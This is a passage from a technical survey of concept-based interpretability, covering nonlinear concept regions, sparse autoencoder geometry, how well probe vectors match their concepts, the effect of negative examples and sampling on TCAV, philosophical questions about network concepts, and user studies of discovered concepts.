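zebra: (−1, −1)
lion: (1, −1)
cow: (−1, 1)

A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but no line separates tiger and zebra from lion and cow. Such a line would need v·z + b to be positive for both striped animals and negative for the other two. Both pairs average (0, 0), so adding the values within each pair gives 2b > 0 for the striped animals and 2b < 0 for the others, which is a contradiction. The difference between the two means is also zero, so it doesn't give a direction either.

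Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept by a region, which can consist of several separate clusters. Their classifier measures how close an activation vector is to the examples with the concept and to those without it, so its boundary can curve. They compared it with linear probes on handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, using 200 examples with each concept and 200 without. Their classifier was substantially more accurate on new examples, especially in later layers. These layers have fewer dimensions, which makes it harder for a flat boundary to separate the examples.

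The two researchers also calculated the share of each class that falls inside a concept's region and compared it with the share that annotators had labelled with the concept. The correlation was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds. The correlation between TCAV scores and the annotators' shares was 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52. This comparison favours regions, because a TCAV score measures how a class score responds to steps along the concept vector, not how often the concept occurs.

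A region says little about whether the network can use a concept. If only a weighted sum follows the layer, as it does just before the class scores, no score can respond to stripes as such in the four-animal example. If another layer with ReLU follows, it can compute

ReLU(z₁ + z₂) + ReLU(−z₁ − z₂)

which is 2 for tiger and zebra and 0 for lion and cow. Stripes then become linearly readable one layer later.

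Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, keep the idea of a direction but allow it to change from one input to the next. They train a concept model c(z), which need not be linear, and take its gradient ∇c, the direction in which the concept increases fastest at a given point. If s is a class score, the concept gradient is

(∇c · ∇s) / ‖∇c‖²

It estimates how much the score changes per unit of change in the concept when the activations move only as far as needed to produce that change. For a linear concept, ∇c is the same vector v everywhere, and the result has the same sign as the usual measure, ∇s·v/‖v‖.

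In the four-animal example, c = z₁z₂ is 1 for striped animals and −1 for the others, and its gradient is (z₂, z₁). The stripes direction is therefore (1, 1) for the tiger and (−1, −1) for the zebra. If the tiger score is z₁ + z₂, the concept gradient is 1 for the tiger and −1 for the zebra, so more stripes raise the tiger score for the tiger and lower it for the zebra. A single stripes vector would give the same value for both animals.

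Bai and colleagues tested how well each method ranked the concepts that mattered for real images. In each method's best layer, concept gradients had 6% higher recall among the 30 top-ranked concepts than concept vectors did. Averaged over layers, their recall was 30% higher, so a large part of the benefit is that the choice of layer matters less. The drawback is that the concept model, which they make by retraining part of the network on concept labels, may learn to recognise the concept in a way that the original network does not.

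### Concepts with several dimensions

Vielhaben and colleagues allow a concept to be any linear subspace, such as a plane, and let the number of dimensions differ between concepts. They try to write each activation vector as a combination of as few others as possible. These combinations tend to use vectors from the same subspace, so they show which vectors belong together. PCA within each group then gives the directions that span the concept.

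A single filter, a set of perpendicular directions and a set of arbitrary directions are all special cases of representing concepts as subspaces. The researchers report that they needed far fewer subspaces than single directions to account for the same share of the model's predictions. This is partly expected because a plane can hold more information than a line, so the total number of dimensions matters as well as the number of concepts. But for a concept like the day of the week, one plane is easier to interpret than several directions that each represent part of it.

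Even if a concept's representation has many dimensions, its strength can be a single number. Kůr and colleagues first extract the representation, then use it to compute how present the concept is on a scale from 0 to 1.

### The geometry a sparse autoencoder presupposes

Discovery methods also assume that concepts have a certain shape. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that every sparse autoencoder design suits concepts with a particular geometry and tends to miss others, because the design limits which inputs can activate each dictionary entry.

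With ReLU or JumpReLU, an entry is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. The top-k rule keeps only the k largest entries active, so the region where an entry is active can have a more flexible shape, which depends mainly on angle. But k is the same for every input, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

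Hindupur and colleagues tested both limits on artificial data. In the first test, each concept was a cluster of points in a plane, and the clusters lay at different distances from the centre. No straight line could separate the inner clusters from the rest. They scored each entry with F1, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of the concept it covers, and has a maximum of 1. Entries from ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders scored 1 on an outer cluster but at most 0.5 on an inner one. In the second test, five concepts had between 6 and 126 dimensions. A top-k autoencoder explained 80% of a concept's variation only when k was larger than the concept's number of dimensions.

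Their alternative, SpaDE, measures the distance from the activations to a set of learned points and turns the distances into weights that add up to 1. Many of the weights are zero, and the number of nonzero weights can vary from input to input. SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. On DINOv2's activations for ten classes of photographs, its best entries matched some classes perfectly, including French horns and petrol pumps. These tests used concepts that exclude one another, and the artificial data suited SpaDE, which assumes that distance separates concepts. Hindupur and colleagues warn that SpaDE can split concepts too finely, and they don't claim it is the best design in general.

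*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two ways for a dictionary to represent a curved concept. A fixed group of entries can span the space that contains the curve, or the entries can act as landmarks along it. For the weekday circle, three vectors 120° apart can reach every point of the plane with non-negative weights, while seven landmarks could each mark one day. An analyst who examined the entries one at a time would find three directions that are hard to name in the first case and seven separate concepts in the second. In both cases, the analyst would have to examine the entries together to see the circle.

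### When a straight line is good enough

Much of this counter-evidence fits a weaker form of linearity. Engels and colleagues call their circles linear because they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and they used a linear probe to find the weekday's position in that subspace. Vielhaben and colleagues point out that just before a linear final layer, linear subspaces are the most general structure the network can separate. Bai and colleagues accept that an ordinary concept vector works well when a linear model predicts the concept accurately.

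A linear probe is a sensible first choice for detecting a concept. Testing it and a region classifier on the same new examples shows how much accuracy is lost by using a flat boundary, though the more flexible classifier may do some of the recognition itself. Even in the circle example, a linear probe can detect Monday perfectly, so good accuracy alone doesn't justify using the probe's vector for other purposes.

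Changing a concept requires more care. A vector that changes Monday to Tuesday doesn't move every day forward by one. A step that stops halfway along the circle may produce activations that are rare in normal text. Before interpreting how the output responds, an analyst can check whether real inputs produce similar activations, as Gupta and colleagues did with web text.

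## Does a concept vector capture the concept it is named after?

An analyst who trains a probe on photographs labeled "horse" will call the result the horse vector, but the vector may partly represent the fields, fences and riders in the same photographs. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues use the term concept alignment for how well a vector matches the intended concept.

### Probes trained without the concept

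One of their experiments compared ordinary probes with probes trained on the ordinary probes' false positives. For horses, the second probe learned to separate 50 horse-free images that the first had wrongly flagged from the 50 horse-free images in the first probe's training set. The second probes were trained without any examples of the concept, yet they reached 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with about 0.09 for vectors of different concepts.

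Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the ordinary probes' accuracy comes from spurious correlations, meaning features that help predict the concept but aren't necessary for it. The false positives alone don't establish this, because they all lie on the horse side of the first probe's boundary. A probe that learns to pick them out will therefore tend to recover the first vector, even if that vector is faithful. The two probes also share the same 50 negative images, which makes their vectors more alike. And some false positives resemble the concept. For dogs, the researchers note that features of living animals seem to matter, and these are closer to the concept than a lawn is.

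The researchers also tried removing an ordinary vector's component along the false-positive vector. Pictures generated to strongly activate the "car" vector contained road and vegetation before the subtraction and much less of both afterwards. But if both vectors contain real features of cars, the subtraction weakens those too.

### Changing the background

For a more direct test, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues kept the object in each test image but replaced the background with a random image that didn't contain the concept. The accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 82.9% on the unaltered images to 55.1% on the new backgrounds. Guessing gives 50%, so the probes lost about 85% of their advantage over guessing.

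Part of the fall may come from the collages, which look unlike the photographs used to train the probes and the network. But probes trained to mark the object's position lost only four percentage points, so the collages still contained some usable information about the objects.

The researchers also measured where in the image a probe finds its evidence. The reading v·z + b is a sum over the positions of the layer's grid, so each position p makes a contribution

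φ_p = v_p·z_p + b/P

where v_p and z_p are the weights and activations at that position and P is the number of positions. The segmentation score is the share of all positive contributions that falls inside the annotators' mask of the object. For ordinary probes it was 0.161. A probe that spread its evidence evenly would score whatever share of the image the object covers, so a comparison between methods is more informative than any single score.

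The table compares several ways to obtain the vector. "Pooled" means that every grid position shares the same weights, so there are far fewer to learn. The mask-trained probes learn to make the contributions match the mask. The mixture is the average of the classifier's vector and the mask-trained one.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy on new backgrounds | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 |
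| Classifier, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 |
| Mean difference | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 |
| Mean difference, pooled | 82.3% | 53.9% | 0.155 |
| Mask-trained | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 |
| Mask-trained, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 |
| Mixture, pooled | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 |

Pooling improves accuracy on both kinds of image, probably because a probe with fewer weights is less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Masks help most on new backgrounds, but they greatly reduce accuracy on ordinary images. The mask-trained probes also tend to favour textures. For cars, they responded to shiny metal, while the classifiers responded to wheels and the road under the car. No method reached 61% on the new backgrounds.

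Maps of the contributions showed that probes for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. Pooled probes relied on these corners much less.

More training images helped the classifiers and the mask-trained probes, but not the mean difference. If 99 of 100 horse photographs contain grass, their average still contains grass at almost full strength, but a classifier can adjust its boundary to classify the one photograph without grass correctly.

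A third test measures how far the reading shifts when somebody alters the image without changing the concept, for example by mirroring it. If Δz is the resulting change in activations and v has length 1, the robustness score is the average of

1 − |v·Δz| / ‖Δz‖

Ordinary probes scored about 0.98 to 0.99 for mirroring, noise and removing colour, and 0.94 for new backgrounds. A random vector would score above 0.99, because almost any two directions in a space with 100,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The score of 0.94 therefore suggests that the vector is unusually sensitive to the background.

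However, a small step along the dog vector raised the network's probability for a given dog breed in about 70% of dog photographs. For most unrelated classes, the figure was near 50%, as it would be for an irrelevant concept. This held for every type of probe, which suggests that the vectors partly represent the dog itself as well as its surroundings.

### Where the concept images come from

A concept vector also depends on which dataset its labelled images come from. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained vectors for the same 32 concepts on two datasets, ADE20K and Pascal, which are both part of Broden. They used a single network, a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The vectors detected their concepts well, with average areas under the ROC curve of 0.92 and 0.88, but the two vectors for a concept had an average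 cosine similarity of only about 0.08. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock".

Two very different vectors can both detect a concept if the network encodes several signs of it. Some of the difference may also be noise, since vectors trained on separate halves of one dataset would differ too. Comparing the vectors from such halves would show how much of the difference comes from changing the dataset.

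The researchers used Network Dissection to label 123 filters with each dataset, and 60 of the filters received very different labels. One was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20K and a horse detector with Pascal. Noise in training can't explain these differences, because Network Dissection doesn't train anything.

Explanations of whole classes also changed with the dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts the network's answer from the concepts annotated in each image. With ADE20K, the leading concepts for an ice-hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, whereas with Pascal they were plaything and road. The datasets differ greatly in content. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20K's. The researchers therefore recommend using concept images that resemble the network's training data.

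They also recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn from a network's activations. In their tests, toilets, showers and bathtubs were harder to recognise than bathrooms, so they doubt that a network identifies bathrooms through these objects. But a network can combine several unreliable signs into a reliable classification, so a concept that is hard to detect may still contribute to the result.

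### What the negative images decide

Analysts tend to give less thought to the images without the concept, although these affect the vector just as much. Schnoor and colleagues treat the concept vector as a random quantity, because it depends on which images the analyst happens to draw. Let the concept images have mean activations μ₊ and covariance Σ₊, and let the other images have μ₋ and Σ₋. With n₊ and n₋ images in the two groups, the mean-difference vector has

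mean: μ₊ − μ₋
covariance: Σ₊/n₊ + Σ₋/n₋

Both groups enter these formulas in the same way. If the analyst replaces random photographs with photographs of empty pastures, μ₋ moves towards grass, and the horse vector moves away from it by the same amount.

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the choice of negative images can matter. The researchers trained a ResNet50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and looked for vectors for signs that dermatologists use, such as regular and irregular vascular structures. With random images as negatives, the probes were right only 50–65% of the time. Accuracy rose to 60–75% with images that experts had labelled as lacking the structure, but the vectors for opposite signs were then often more similar to each other than to any other vector. For example, the vector for regular vascular structures had a positive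 similarity only with the vector for irregular ones.

Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negatives caused this. A small example shows how it can happen. Let one activation be 2 if vascular structures are present and 0 if they are absent. Let another be 1 for regular structures, −1 for irregular ones and 0 if there are none. Compared with images that lack the structures, the mean differences are

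regular: (2, 1)
irregular: (2, −1)

The vectors for regular and irregular vascular structures have a cosine similarity of 0.6, because both mostly represent the presence of vascular structures. Using irregular structures as the negatives for regular ones gives the vector (0, 2), which represents only regularity. A concept vector always represents a contrast between positive and negative examples, so what it captures depends on the choice of negatives.

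Nicolson and colleagues decided that neither set of vectors was fit to interpret, even though the resulting TCAV scores looked convincing. A TCAV score is the share of a class's inputs for which a small step along the concept vector raises the class score. The scores for irregular structures were high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. For many of the medical signs, the scores also agreed across layers with either set of negatives. An analyst who only compared the scores with medical knowledge would probably have accepted them.

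The freedom to choose also leaves room for manipulation. For three classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Schnoor and colleagues chose in advance whether the concept should appear to raise or lower the class score. They then altered the concept vector of a ResNet-18 to push the results that way. This is a worst case, because they worked directly in latent space and didn't show that selecting ordinary photographs could have the same effect. Still, an auditor who receives TCAV scores from a network's developer has good reason to ask for the negative images too.

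### Concepts that occur together

Nicolson and colleagues call a concept vector entangled with a second concept if it also gives higher readings to images with the second concept than to images without it. To study this, they created Elements, a dataset of computer-generated shapes in which they control which properties occur together, and trained networks on three versions of it:

- All combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally likely. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity.
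- Only triangles could be red, though triangles could have other colours. The two vectors became slightly similar.
- Red and triangle always occurred together. The two vectors were almost as similar as repeated vectors for one concept.

In the version of the dataset where only triangles could be red, "red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour is irrelevant to the class. The network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles among the 5,000 test images. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably didn't use red and that entanglement produced the misleading score. But the network could also achieve perfect accuracy while using red as extra evidence for a triangle, because every red shape in this dataset is a triangle. Testing the network on red striped squares, which the dataset doesn't contain, would help to decide between the two explanations.

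Concepts that exclude each other are often entangled too. The vector for "red" tends to have negative similarities with those for "blue" and "green", so it partly means "not blue" and "not green". In the photographs used by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, where toilets appear indoors and the sky mostly outdoors, the vectors for "sky" and "toilet" had a cosine similarity of −0.37, even though the two concepts aren't opposites.

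If the concept images cause the entanglement, more varied images can reduce it. An analyst could add images of horses on beaches and of pastures without horses. This may not help if the network never had to learn to distinguish the two properties, for example because red and triangle always occurred together in training.

### Layers and positions

The analyst also has to choose a layer, and vectors for the same concept in two layers need not have the same effect. Let f be the part of the network between the layers. Nicolson and colleagues call the vectors v₁ and v₂ consistent if, for every input,

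f(z + v₁) = f(z) + v₂

They prove that a smooth f can satisfy this only if it is the sum of a linear function, a constant and a part that repeats with every step of v₁. Trained networks are unlikely to have this form. With ReLU, for example, a step of 1 from −2 leaves the output at 0, but the same step from 1 raises it by 1, so no single v₂ matches both changes.

Exact consistency is a strict requirement, and an analyst may only care whether the layers lead to the same conclusion. To measure this, Nicolson and colleagues compared each layer's TCAV score with the average score of vectors trained on random images. Their consistency score is 1 if all layers lie on the same side of that average and 0 if they are evenly split. It averaged 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, so most layers agreed. However, 23% of the results on Elements and 14% on ImageNet scored 0.5 or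 less, so in those cases at least a quarter of the layers lay on the opposite side from the rest.

Probe accuracy doesn't show which layer's results to trust. Probes for "striped" were more than 96% accurate in every ImageNet layer tested, but only the results from a late layer suggested that stripes make the network more likely to answer "tiger" or "leopard". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues likewise found several late layers in which the dog vector had no clear effect on predictions of dog breeds. They attribute this to poor alignment between the vector and the concept, since linear probes tend to detect concepts more easily in later layers.

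A vector can also represent a concept at a particular place in the image. If the probe receives the whole grid of a layer, it can give the same channel different weights at different positions. Nicolson and colleagues computed the length of the weight vector at each position. When all the training examples had stripes on one side, the weights were largest on that side, so the vector represented "stripes on the left" or "stripes on the right". In the melanoma case, the vector for dark image borders responded mainly to the top edge. Flipping the training images at random made this probe more accurate, although the weights remained lopsided.

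Dependence on position can be useful. The researchers trained a network to recognise striped triangles on the left of the picture. As they should be, its TCAV scores were high for stripes on the left but often no different from chance for stripes on the right. Pooling would have removed this distinction, so pooling suits concepts whose position doesn't matter.

### Sampling, and why a stable vector can be wrong

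Redrawing the random negative examples changes the concept vector, even when every other choice is fixed. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* shows that with N random examples and a fixed set of concept examples, the variance of the vector falls roughly as 1/N, so using four times as many random examples roughly halves the standard deviation. The proofs cover several types of classifier and the mean difference, under conditions the paper describes as mild. Its experiments on images, text, tables, and models that combine images with text show the same pattern.

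This result leaves out the variance that comes from the choice of concept images. In the covariance formula of Schnoor and colleagues, more random images shrink the random-image term, Σ₋/n₋, but have no effect on the concept-image term, Σ₊/n₊. If both groups vary equally and the analyst starts with 50 images of each, even an unlimited supply of random images would only halve the total variance.

A TCAV score can stay unstable even when the vector becomes stable. The score measures only the fraction of inputs on which the effect is positive. If a tenth of the zebra photographs have effects very close to zero, tiny changes in the vector can flip their signs and shift the score by up to 0.1. In many of the study's experiments, the variance of the score stopped falling as N grew. Averaging the score over several independent runs does help, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional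 to the number of runs. An analyst with 2,000 random images can therefore get a more stable score by dividing them among several runs, or a more stable vector by using them all at once.

A concept vector can be stable and still be wrong. Suppose that 90% of the horse photographs and 10% of the random ones contain grass, and that horses and grass each add a fixed vector to the activations. As more images are drawn in the same way, the mean difference approaches the horse vector plus 0.8 times the grass vector, rather than the horse vector alone.

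The mean difference illustrates the gap between stability and accuracy. For a given amount of computing time, it was the most stable estimator in the variability study's comparison on tabular data, but it had the lowest accuracy of the methods in the table for the background test of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues. The variability study's claims are limited to stability, and it does not assess which method gives the best vectors.

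### When does a network have a concept?

Even if a horse vector passes all these tests, the analyst may have read the concept of a horse into a network that doesn't have it. The philosopher Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, starts from the undemanding view that having a concept means having certain abilities and requires neither consciousness nor mental states.

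Following Frege, Räz distinguishes a concept's extension, which is the things that fall under it, from its meaning. Activations that separate cats from other things show that a network has the extension of "cat". To have the meaning, the network must also represent some of the relations between concepts, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur and four legs. Räz finds some evidence of this in networks that develop concepts nobody labelled. For example, Bau and colleagues reported that a network trained to recognise scenes had developed a detector for aeroplanes, which are relevant to both airfields and hangars.

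People specify or recognise these concepts through a limited set of examples, and such a set is compatible with many meanings. Quine raised this problem for translation. A linguist who hears the word "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past can't tell from those occasions alone whether it means a rabbit or an attached part of one. In Räz's example, a network responds to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see an aeroplane.

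He adds van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument that the best explanation on a limited list may still be false. This applies to Network Dissection, which has a fixed list of labels, and seems to apply even more strongly to a single probe, because the analyst considers only one label. Concept vectors have the advantage that the user can keep adding examples to exclude alternatives, as Räz acknowledges, but no finite set of examples excludes them all.

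The same problem arises with children. Nobody can prove from a finite number of occasions that a child means rabbit by the word "rabbit", yet people credit children with the concept once they apply it to new cases and draw sensible conclusions from it. In practice, it matters which alternatives the evidence has excluded. A network that confuses horses with pastures will make errors on images of horses on beaches, so that confusion is worth testing for. An alternative that never leads to a different answer matters much less.

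A probe also can't show whether the network uses what the probe detects, which matters if concepts are abilities. Räz accepts suitable patterns in the hidden layers as a sign that a network has a concept's extension. On a generous reading, this would credit the network with every distinction that an outsider can extract from its activations. It seems better to require that the network use the distinction, so that changing the horse information changes its later processing in ways that fit horses.

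Some networks may learn a category that doesn't correspond to any single human concept. In the version of Elements where red and triangle always occurred together, "red", "triangle" and "red triangle" describe the training images equally well, and the task didn't require the network to separate them.

Räz suggests that networks may form their concepts together as a set, shaped by the task and by limited capacity. He compares this with colour words, where the boundaries of one term depend on the others because languages with more terms divide the whole range of colours differently. If networks work like this, examining one vector at a time could miss part of what determines its meaning.

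He suggests looking for the same concept with several independent methods and testing the methods on synthetic data with known intermediate concepts, which Elements provides. For instance, a concept vector and a generated picture that agree are better evidence than either alone. But both can still be wrong in the same way, because a person has to choose the examples and interpret the picture.

### Checks for a practitioner

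An analyst who wants to rely on a concept vector can take the following steps:

- Decide on the contrast before collecting images. Negatives for "horse" should include pastures, stables and riders without horses. Negatives for "regular structures" should include irregular ones.
- Use concept images that resemble the network's training data. If there is a second source, train another vector on it and test each vector on the other source's images.
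- Look at the images without the concept that the probe ranks highest, and map where in the image the evidence comes from.
- Report accuracy on new backgrounds next to ordinary accuracy. If there are no masks for making collages, even a small collection of unusual photographs is useful.
- Compare the vector with those for opposite concepts and for likely companions, such as "grass" and "outdoors". An unexpected similarity calls for a closer look at the images.
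- Repeat the analysis in several layers. Pool over positions if the concept's location doesn't matter, and otherwise check where the weights are largest.
- Draw new random negatives and measure how much the result changes. Use many negatives for a stable vector and several runs for a stable TCAV score.

If a horse vector misses horses on beaches, the analyst can add images of horses on beaches and of empty pastures to the training set and retrain. If it still fails, "horse or pasture" would be a more accurate label than "horse". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues warn that a test is no longer diagnostic once the probe has trained on the same alterations, so the analyst should reserve some kinds of unusual image for testing.

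## Do people recognise the concepts that the methods find?

Discovered concepts come without names, so people have to name them from the images or passages with the highest weights. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues observe that researchers often scrutinise discovered vectors but rarely question those trained on labels. User studies have tested discovered concepts in three ways:

- Coherence: can people see that a concept's examples belong together?
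- Naming: do different people describe the examples with the same words?
- Use: does the concept help people predict the network's output or do a task?

Thirty people might agree that a set of image pieces shows wheels but still be unable to predict which photographs the network will classify as police vans.

### Finding the odd one out

In the usual test of coherence, people try to find the one example in a set that doesn't belong. Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people sets of six images. Half of the sets were built from ACE's concepts and half from hand-labelled concepts in Broden. The participants found the odd image 99% of the time for ACE and 97% of the time for the hand-labelled concepts, compared with 17% for guessing. Both scores are so close to perfect that the test can't show which kind of concept is more coherent. ACE's sets also included only segments that had passed its filtering.

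CRAFT's concepts did less well on a similar test. Fel and colleagues showed people sets of five crops in which the odd one came from a different concept of the same class, so the odd crop could easily show a similar scene. The 36 machine-learning experts found it 70% of the time and the 37 other volunteers 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. When the researchers split the concepts into sub-concepts, the scores rose to 75% and 67%, but only the non-experts' improvement was statistically significant. Participants also judged whether a crop fitted better with its concept or its sub-concept, and both groups chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because a narrower group will usually look more like any one of its members.

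Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, studied 767 single units, mostly filters, from nine vision networks. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then had to say which of two new images activated it more. More than 1,900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave over 130,000 answers.

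People were right about 80% of the time for every network, compared with 50% for guessing. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about a million. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and two newer designs, ConvNeXt and ViT, scored slightly lower. Real images helped people more than images generated to activate the unit.

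The 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two test images were the most and least activating ones in the dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues report that performance dropped sharply when they chose less extreme images. A person may recognise the images that activate a unit most without knowing which other images activate it. The study tested individual units, so it does not show whether the entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary are easier to interpret in large networks.

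### Agreeing on a name

Ghorbani and colleagues also showed 30 people four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class, and asked which set was more meaningful. People picked the concept 96% of the time. They then described their choice in one word. On average, only 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% used one of the two most common words.

Some of the disagreement was about how much the concept covered. For one set of images, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". Both descriptions fit the pictures, but they lead to different predictions. If the concept is "person", it should also be present in a photograph of somebody's back. The examples alone may not show which word is right, and a majority vote among viewers doesn't either, because the viewers don't know how the network responds to other images.

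Ratings of clarity have the same limitation. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), 42 people looked for odd passages and rated each concept from 1 to 5 for clarity, consistency and relevance. A separate experiment with 24 participants measured whether the explanations help people predict the model's output.

### Predicting the network

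Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, designed the protocol that later allowed a direct comparison of concepts with heatmaps. A participant studies five images together with the network's answers and an explanation of each. The explanations then disappear, and the participant predicts the network's answers for seven new images. This happens three times. Hiding the explanations matters because an explanation could simply give away the answer. The score for an explanation method, called Utility, is

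Utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

with accuracy averaged over the three rounds. A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. Another group received heatmaps that had nothing to do with the network, to check whether any picture would make people pay more attention.

The researchers recruited 1,150 people through Mechanical Turk and analysed about 30 for each method and task. The three tasks were:

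- Huskies and wolves: the network relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Half of its answers were wrong, so knowing the animals didn't help.
- Leaves: the network sorted two plant families that people without training can't tell apart by leaf shape.
- Red foxes and kit foxes: the network was again wrong on half of the images, and the participants had to work out when.

Fel and colleagues used the same protocol to test ACE and CRAFT, with 22 to 32 people per method and task. They tested CRAFT with its concepts alone and with maps added to show where each concept appears in an image.

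| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated heatmap | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Best of six heatmap methods | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT helped most with the huskies and wolves. People who had trained with its concepts and maps predicted the network's answer correctly 94% of the time, compared with 62% for people without explanations. On the leaves, its lead over the best heatmap was too small to be good evidence of a real difference, given the size of the groups. The baseline and heatmap scores come from the 2021 study, so some of the differences may be due to comparing people recruited at different times.

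ACE's results show that concepts can be coherent without being useful. In the earlier test, people almost always identified the image that didn't belong to an ACE concept, but ACE's explanations helped much less than CRAFT's with the huskies and wolves. With the foxes, people who had seen ACE's concepts were right 47% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had seen no explanation.

Neither ACE nor CRAFT helped people with the foxes, which is evidence against one explanation of why heatmaps fail. Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, and suggested that people needed to know what the network detected in a region as well as which regions it used. Concepts are supposed to provide that information. The concepts may have been too coarse to express the difference between two kinds of fox, or the network's errors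 may have followed no rule that people could learn from 15 examples.

A common measure of heatmap quality is how far the class score falls when the pixels the heatmap ranks highest are removed. Colin and colleagues found that a good result on this measure did not predict a high Utility score, and the relation may even have been slightly negative. They tested only heatmaps here, but the problem extends to concepts. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) says that discovery methods often favour either finding concepts people understand or accurately measuring how much the concepts matter to the model, at the expense of the other.

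### How many concepts can people use?

A concept explanation is often a weighted sum of concepts. One example from Ramaswamy and colleagues explains the answer "bedroom" with 37 concepts, beginning with +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table and +1.3 for sky. To apply it, a person has to decide whether each concept is in the picture.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether people recognise the concepts in explanations, using 125 participants on Mechanical Turk. Each person saw ten images. Three groups were given explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked the ones they saw in each image, and a program used their marks to calculate scores for four possible classes. A fourth group saw ten example images of each class instead. The test included only images for which the explanation matched the network's answer when given the correct concept labels, so a participant who marked every concept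 correctly would always have reached that answer.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Network's answer predicted | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

When shown more concepts, people took longer and missed a larger share of those present, and their predictions didn't improve. The advantage over example images was also small. Scores varied so much between participants that a difference of five percentage points could easily be due to chance if the groups were about equal in size. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred concept explanations to heatmaps and examples because they resemble human reasoning, but this preference doesn't mean that people predict the network's output any better.

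In a second task, the participants chose how many concepts they preferred an explanation to have, after seeing how many of the network's answers explanations of each length could account for. Eight concepts received 28% of the votes, 16 received 33%, 32 received 21%, and 64 received only 6%. The researchers recommend a limit of 32, which is far below the 112 attributes in the bird bottlenecks or the 1,197 classes in Broden.

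The number 32 is a preference more than a measured limit of ability. Recognition had already dropped when the number of concepts rose from 8 to 16, and the prediction task included no lists longer than 32. Most participants also had little experience with machine learning. The researchers acknowledge that an engineer looking for a fault may accept a longer list if it explains more of the network's behaviour. For a reader who has to check every entry by eye, though, eight concepts worked as well as 32 and took a third of the time.

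### Teaching concepts to grandmasters

In these studies, people looked for concepts they already knew. A network that outperforms people may also have concepts that nobody has described. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing against itself. They extracted concepts from the network and chose positions that illustrate each one. Four top grandmasters worked on these positions, and all four got better at solving them.

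This is a demanding test of usefulness, because grandmasters already know most of what there is to learn from human chess. It also doesn't require players to name the concept, since a player can find the right move in a new position without being able to say in one word what the positions have in common.

Four players are enough to show that strong experts can improve by studying material of this kind, but not to estimate how much a typical grandmaster would gain. If each player had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would have improved in one case out of 16. With so few people, it is also hard to separate learning the concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style of play, or from differences in difficulty between positions. A better score shows that the player chose better moves, but the player may have used a different idea from the one in the network.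 Schut and colleagues describe their result as a first milestone, which seems fair.

### Automatic naming

No group of volunteers can name the 131,000 entries of a large sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Researchers therefore leave this to language models, using a procedure that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023) for the single neurons of GPT-2:

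1. Collect the passages in which the entry is most active, and mark how active it is on each token.
2. Ask a language model to describe what the highly active tokens have in common.
3. Give a language model the description and new passages, and ask it to predict the entry's activation on each token.
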